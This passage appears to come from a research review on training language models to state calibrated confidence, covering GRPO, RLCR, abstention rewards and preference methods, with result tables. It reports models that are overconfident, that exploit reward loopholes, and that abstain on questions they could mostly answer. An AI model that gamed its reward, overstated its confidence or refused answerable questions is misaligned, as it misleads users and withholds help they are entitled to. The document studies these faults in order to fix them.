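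Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory experiments to estimate the probability that disrupting one gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual result. With standard GRPO, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, it was 0.036, and two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced similarly low errors. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed.

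A small example shows the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a group contains just two predictions, 70% and 90%. The first two columns of figures give the logarithmic rewards:

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | After the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70% of cases) | −0.36 | −0.11 | −1 and +1 |
| Does not happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | +1 and −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.4 and +0.4 |

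Before the division, the honest prediction has the higher average reward, because the overconfident prediction usually earns slightly more but sometimes earns much less. The division makes all these differences the same size, so the overconfident prediction then has the higher average.

Preference comparisons have the same weakness, because they also discard the size of a difference. The flaw is therefore not specific to preferences, and developers can remove it from GRPO by not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

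### Paying for honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* keeps the point for a right answer and adds a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence, the combination whose derivation came earlier. The paper calls the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. These are the results for the models trained on HotpotQA:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
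|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It also raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model's confidence now helped distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Leng and colleagues' repaired reward models, by contrast, had mostly lowered confidence on correct and wrong answers alike. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%.

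RLCR also instructs the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers gave the RLVR model the same instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they tried RLCR on Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on their mathematics tests was 56.5% with RLCR and 60.4% with ordinary RLVR, but the RLVR model did not have to state its confidence. When it did have to, it scored 57.4%, so the penalty itself lowered accuracy by about one point on average. The difference varied by test, and on AIME 2024 accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with RLVR.

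One proposed explanation for the loss is a conflict inside the network. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so an update that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, even when the model is overconfident and needs to lower it.

To fix this, they reward the answer and the confidence separately, and let each reward adjust only the part of the text it concerns. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were right. With this method, accuracy was 60.8% and the ECE was 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled.

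### Three outcomes instead of two

A developer can also leave probabilities out of the reward and stop treating "I don't know" as an error. Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As in the earlier worked model, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering on questions the model would get right less than half the time.

They also tried paying −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which moves the break-even point to 25% and 75%. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help:

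| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or wrong only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A reward of 0 for abstaining halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the right-or-wrong reward. The model still answered more questions correctly than before training.

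Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 made the model abstain on another 9.7% of the questions, which removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones. The model would have got about 63% of these questions right. At this reward, abstaining scores better than answering whenever the chance of being right is below the break-even point of 75%, so the developer's choice of reward, not a fault in training, made this model too cautious.

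Without documents, the model could answer fewer questions correctly, and the trade-off was different. For Qwen2.5-7B, the three-way reward reduced the average share of wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also reduced the average share of right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The same study shows why it matters that the model learns from its own attempts. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate the answer "I don't know" on every question it had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics that neither model had trained on, this model abstained on 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%, while the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. This fits Schulman's argument that imitation teaches a model to express doubt without teaching it when to do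 so.

The study's baseline, ordinary RLHF, had mixed results. With documents, RLHF reduced Llama's average share of wrong answers from 54.1% to 49.6%. Without them, it raised the share from 53.1% to 57.8% and reduced right answers from 32.1% to 20.7%. The three-way reward brought wrong answers down to about 20% in both settings.

Shi and colleagues also changed the training questions, replacing 10% of the solvable problems with unanswerable ones for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8% after ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned almost nothing from a 10% share and needed 30%. With a 50% share, one of the larger models lost about ten points of accuracy on solvable problems.

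This reward encourages a narrower kind of abstention than Wei's. Declining a solvable problem earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a model benefits from declining only when the question is flawed, not when a sound question is too hard for it. The tendency to decline did carry over from mathematics to unanswerable factual questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on that test, so the result does not show that the model could still answer ordinary factual questions.

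Ding and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images, using a reward with a safeguard against abstaining too often. "I am not sure" earns a bonus only when most of the model's own attempts at the question are wrong, and is penalised when the question is answerable. They combined this with a Brier penalty. On a test designed to make models report objects that are not in the picture, the expected calibration error was 0.085, compared with 0.272 with ordinary GRPO.

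### Scoring what a reader learns

The rewards described so far suit short answers that each have a single confidence level. But a paragraph makes many claims, and its readers may use it to answer questions the model never saw. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with the reader-based reward described earlier, which scores the probabilities a reader infers from the text.

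The model first had to learn to express doubt in a paragraph. The researchers sampled many paragraphs on the same subject and had a stronger language model merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named the same band, for example, the merged paragraph would name it with high confidence. They fine-tuned the model on these merged paragraphs and then began reinforcement learning.

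In that second stage, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. If a medical note leads a doctor to put 60% on the correct diagnosis, it earns log 0.6, or about −0.5. A confident note that leaves only 1% for the correct diagnosis earns −4.6. A vague note that leads the doctor to give ten conditions equal probability earns −2.3. The reward therefore favours an informative guess that expresses doubt over either a confident wrong answer or a vague one. It also avoids the earlier loophole of a deliberately false answer with zero confidence, because such an answer gives the reader no information about the true one.

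Band and colleagues report that the trained model was about as accurate as strong baselines fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. The evaluation used both people and language models as readers. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, a task absent from the training. The method therefore changes how confident an answer sounds, which is what DeVilling complains about.

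### Preference pairs that teach confidence

Preference optimisation can also teach calibration directly. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to break its answer into single claims and attach a confidence to each. A program looked up evidence for every claim, and another language model then corrected the confidences without changing the claims. Supported claims got a confidence above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5, and unsupported ones near zero. Liu and Wang then used DPO to train Llama to prefer the corrected version.

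The two versions make the same claims, so the preference can concern only the confidence. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded true claims and left the confidence figures alone. The table shows the results on two tests of long answers:

| Stage | FactBench: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Biographies: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
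| After DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After the final stage | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

DPO made the model more accurate and better at telling its true claims from its false ones on both tests. On the biographies, it also more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE), though the original model's token probabilities had an even lower ECE of 0.124. On FactBench, DPO did not change the ECE.

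The way the researchers built the pairs may explain the uneven ECE. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.7 to claims that are true 70% of the time. The correction raises that score if the evidence supports the claim and lowers it to almost zero if it doesn't, so 0.7 never appears in the preferred version. Such pairs should teach the model to give different scores to claims it can already tell apart, but they don't train it to stay at 0.7 when it can't tell them apart.

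As an alternative, Liu and Wang tried adding a Brier term to the reward for true claims and training on the combined reward with GRPO. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. They attribute this partly to most claims becoming true as training went on, which meant high confidence was usually right. They also say that GRPO compares whole answers containing different claims, so differences in content obscured differences in calibration. A preference method thus succeeded where a proper scoring rule had failed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that learning from comparisons must produce overconfidence.

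The final stage subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each claim, to stop the model from padding its answers. With a penalty of 0.6, a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. With a penalty of 1.0, no claim can earn a positive reward, and the model left out much of what it should have covered. At 0.6, it covered about as many of the expected facts as the original model. Users can then trade coverage for accuracy by hiding claims below a chosen confidence.

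### A reward for not recognising a name

A small blog experiment shows that a preference-style reward can also make a model express too much doubt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, kalomaze tried to train Qwen3-8B to stop inventing careers for nonexistent researchers. The training questions were about either made-up researchers or real, well-known ones.

For each question, the blogger generated some answers normally and others with a hidden note telling the model to say it did not know the name. The blogger left the note out of the training data. The doubtful answers were marked as preferred for made-up people, and the ordinary answers for real people. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these pairs therefore could not succeed by always favouring doubt. It ranked every pair in the set correctly.

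In the first attempts, the policy was trained only to maximise the reward model's score, and the training questions contained unequal numbers of real and invented people. The policy became more likely to answer that it did not know real people. The reward model had ranked every pair of answers correctly, but the policy could score higher than any of the preferred answers by writing answers unlike them.

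The blogger then changed both the reward and the training set. The new reward encouraged the model to match the spread of scores of the preferred answers, so a higher score was no longer always better. The new training set contained equal numbers of real and invented researchers. After about 300 steps, the model had learned to express doubt about the invented researchers and still answered questions about the real ones. Its output became slightly more varied instead of collapsing.

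The blogger made both changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It also used only one small model, and the blogger constructed the preferences without human raters. Still, it illustrates that the optimisation target matters separately from the preferences. The post compares a reward model to a GAN's discriminator, and the repair fits that comparison because an ideal GAN also matches a distribution instead of maximising its score.

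### Where the repairs run out

Most of these methods share the limit noted earlier, that someone must know whether an answer is true. *Beyond Binary Rewards* checked HotpotQA answers word for word against a stored answer, Liu and Wang searched for evidence, and Band and colleagues used existing sets of questions and answers. When there is nothing to check an answer against, developers still have to rely on what people prefer.

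Calibration learned on one task also carries over only partly to others. On the six tests outside its training, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.21, half that of the untrained model but still large. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model was 77% confident on average and right 56% of the time. It could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was better calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Most of the models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the gains may differ in size for the largest chatbots.

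Commercial pressure may matter more than either limit. Across Wei and colleagues' four tests with documents, Llama averaged 52.2% right answers and 47.7% wrong answers after training with the right-or-wrong reward. With the three-way reward, it averaged 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and left more than a third of the questions unanswered. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank the first model higher. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing a reasonable request lowered people's ratings more than any other fault. If a developer trains a model to abstain and then applies ordinary preference training, raters with the same tastes could teach it to guess again.
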